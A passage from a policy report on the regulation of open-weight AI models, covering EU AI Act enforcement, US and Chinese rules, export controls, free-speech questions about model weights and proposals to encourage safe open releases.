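For the first year of these rules, the Commission could not punish model developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* describes technical discussions with companies as the main tool of the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for the rules. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, require changes and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

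Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office's powers some of the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. The power to demand access for testing matters less for open models, since the office can download the weights like anyone else. It would need its legal powers to get information that the weights don't contain, such as Google's test scores or the number of tokens Mistral used in training.

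On 11 September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For Gemma, such an order could apply to Google's download pages and hosted service, but not to the copies people already have. A fine would also come too late to prevent the release.

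The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor their models once on the market. An open-weight developer can answer the last question only for its own service. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed training summaries and hadn't taken part in the informal discussions. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission hasn't named any of them, and a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

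Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed Google and Mistral AI as signatories, but not NVIDIA or MiniMax. Any developer of general-purpose models can use the chapters on transparency and copyright, but the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to systemic-risk models. Mistral's signature therefore does not show whether it tested Large 3 for dangerous abilities.

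NVIDIA and MiniMax can comply in other ways, for example by comparing their own practices with the code's and explaining the differences. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain that the Commission expects a report on this through its document system. Companies that haven't signed the code may get more requests for information. NVIDIA should find the training summary easy to write because it has published so much of the data itself.

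### US federal policy and the state laws

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish open models, partly because they could become global standards for business and research, but left the decision to each company. Google and NVIDIA therefore had political support for open releases and no federal duty to test the models before release.

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Mistral Large 3 would need about 407 trillion training tokens to reach that figure. The laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They probably apply to Google because of its largest closed models, but they don't treat Gemma 3 as a frontier model, so they add little information about how Google tested it.

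Federal officials became more interested in restrictions in the summer of 2026, mainly on Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and there was also talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. The July industry letter was a response to such proposals. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the letter that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

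That distinction is sensible because a duty to test a model doesn't stop anyone from publishing a safe one. Deciding what counts as acceptable is difficult, though, when users can undo most of the developer's precautions. A rule that accepted refusal training as enough would achieve little.

### Export controls

Export controls require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology to foreigners. They work best on things that are hard to copy, such as advanced chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration extended them to the weights of some closed models but excluded published weights, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

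The obvious weakness of the exclusion is that a developer could escape the control by giving the model to everyone, including the people the rule was meant to keep it from. But removing the exclusion would come close to banning publication, because developers can't reliably tell who is American on a public download page, and people who download a model legally can send it abroad in minutes.

Such checks are difficult even for a closed service. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. Google couldn't have disabled Gemma 3 in this way. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes the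 Anthropic case and argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

According to an article on Just Security, controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them. This would destroy most of the benefit of openness and do little about misuse inside the United States, the article argues. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that broad controls can push development into other countries and make it harder to see where models end up.

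These arguments are strong against controlling models like the 2025 ones, which had close equivalents elsewhere, but weaker against holding back a model with a new and dangerous ability. Holding back such a model might be worth losing most of the benefits of openness, and the government would have to act before publication.

### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to stop people from publishing. If it protects model weights, a law requiring a licence before release would be a prior restraint, which is a restriction on speech before it is published. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

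The best precedent for developers is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an encryption software case in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could argue the same about weights, which researchers study and exchange. The government could reply that nobody can learn an idea by reading a file of weights, and that people mostly use the file to make a machine work. Source code both conveys ideas and makes machines work, so the precedent doesn't decide whether the First Amendment protects weights.

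Even if weights are speech, the government could regulate their function, for example by banning the publication of models that tests show can help build biological weapons. Courts would be much more likely to strike down a ban on models that repeat Chinese propaganda, because it would target opinions. Chinese companies abroad have little claim to American free-speech rights, but Americans who want to receive their models might have one. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

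Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system either way. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required censors to decide quickly and to go to court to justify a ban, and it required a prompt ruling by a judge.

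For a model, this could mean a fixed period for government testing, after which the developer may publish unless the government persuades a court to block the release. A short deadline would make thorough testing difficult. OpenAI's reviewers had 14 business days for changes to the gpt-oss study, and a test of whether novices can do laboratory work takes much longer. Lawmakers could start the testing period before training ends, as the EU's notification rule does with its deadline, so that testers have time to prepare.

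### Antitrust relief in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes an antitrust exemption for companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Leading American developers want such an exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models.

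It argues that American open releases are too irregular for developers to plan around, which pushes them towards Chinese models. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones 36.5%. Chinese developers also use looser licences. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese ones used the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones.

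The Manhattan Institute also points to a difference in safety between Chinese and American models. In a 2025 government test, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. But people can remove an American model's refusals too, so replacing Chinese models with American ones would help ordinary users more than it would stop determined criminals.

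The independent evaluation is the most useful part of the plan. It would give companies something they want in return for tests that no federal law requires. A fixed schedule is riskier, because a company that had promised a model by June would want the evaluators to pass it by June. The plan would work better if companies faced no penalty for missing the date because a model failed a test. The published models must also be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to release and not a threat to the companies' trade secrets. The Manhattan Institute admits that few models may meet all these conditions.

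In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) prefers that the government set performance and safety criteria in advance and pay tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet them. This could attract companies that don't need antitrust relief, such as start-ups that find it hard to raise money for a product they give away. The criteria would have to include resistance to tampering, or the government might pay for models whose refusals someone could remove in ten minutes.

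### The rules for MiniMax in China

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that offers a chatbot there must keep its answers within the state's content rules. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register with the authorities. The measures don't cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. MiniMax therefore has duties for its Chinese services, but the measures barely address model weights that it releases for download abroad.

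A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee describes how to test a generative AI service. The company must have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a second set of at least 500 acceptable questions. These requirements are more specific than anything in the EU's guidelines. But many of the forbidden answers concern politics, and a high refusal rate in MiniMax's own service doesn't show how M2 behaves after someone has retrained it.

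China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, warns that faults in open models can spread to the systems people build on them. However, the framework is guidance and doesn't require developers to test for tampering.

MiniMax and NVIDIA have also joined a voluntary international pledge that 16 companies, including Google and Mistral, signed in Seoul in 2024 (MLex, 2025). The signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to release a model if they couldn't keep the risks below them. All four developers have thus accepted that some models are too dangerous to publish. However, the pledge has no penalty for ignoring it, and M2's model card doesn't mention a threshold or a test of one.

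### What one government can achieve alone

A rule in one jurisdiction helps others most when it requires developers to publish information. If the European Commission makes Mistral or MiniMax publish a training summary, researchers in Brazil and Japan can read it without their own countries passing a similar law. The same would be true of safety test results if they were public.

Users can avoid restrictions on release much more easily. According to a second article on Just Security, many would switch to Chinese models if the United States stopped American developers from publishing weights. As a rough estimate from the download figures, the Chinese share of downloads would rise from 41% to about 65% if American models disappeared and their users chose among the rest in the same proportions as everyone else. American rules would then apply to fewer of the open models in use.

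The EU has more influence over foreign developers because many of them want European customers. But a developer can exclude the EU in its licence, as the Chinese company Tencent has done with some Hunyuan models. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that company as the provider. This gives the company's customers some protection, but it doesn't cover a European who downloads the model for private use or a criminal elsewhere who uses it to attack a European hospital.

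Governments can still regulate companies within their borders, whatever model those companies use. They can require a hospital to test an AI system before using it to treat patients, or a cloud provider to act against customers who run a model for fraud. Such rules apply equally to Gemma and M2, and a developer abroad can't undo them, but they don't cover people who run a small model at home.

Holding back a dangerous model would require at least the United States and China to agree. Hedlin thinks this would be easier if both countries published advanced open models, because each would be giving up something comparable. If only China had such models, an American proposal to restrict them could look like an attempt to damage a competitor. Other countries would eventually have to join, because companies in many of them could afford 10²⁵ operations, which cost about $11 million at $2 an hour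 for an H100 running at half its peak speed.
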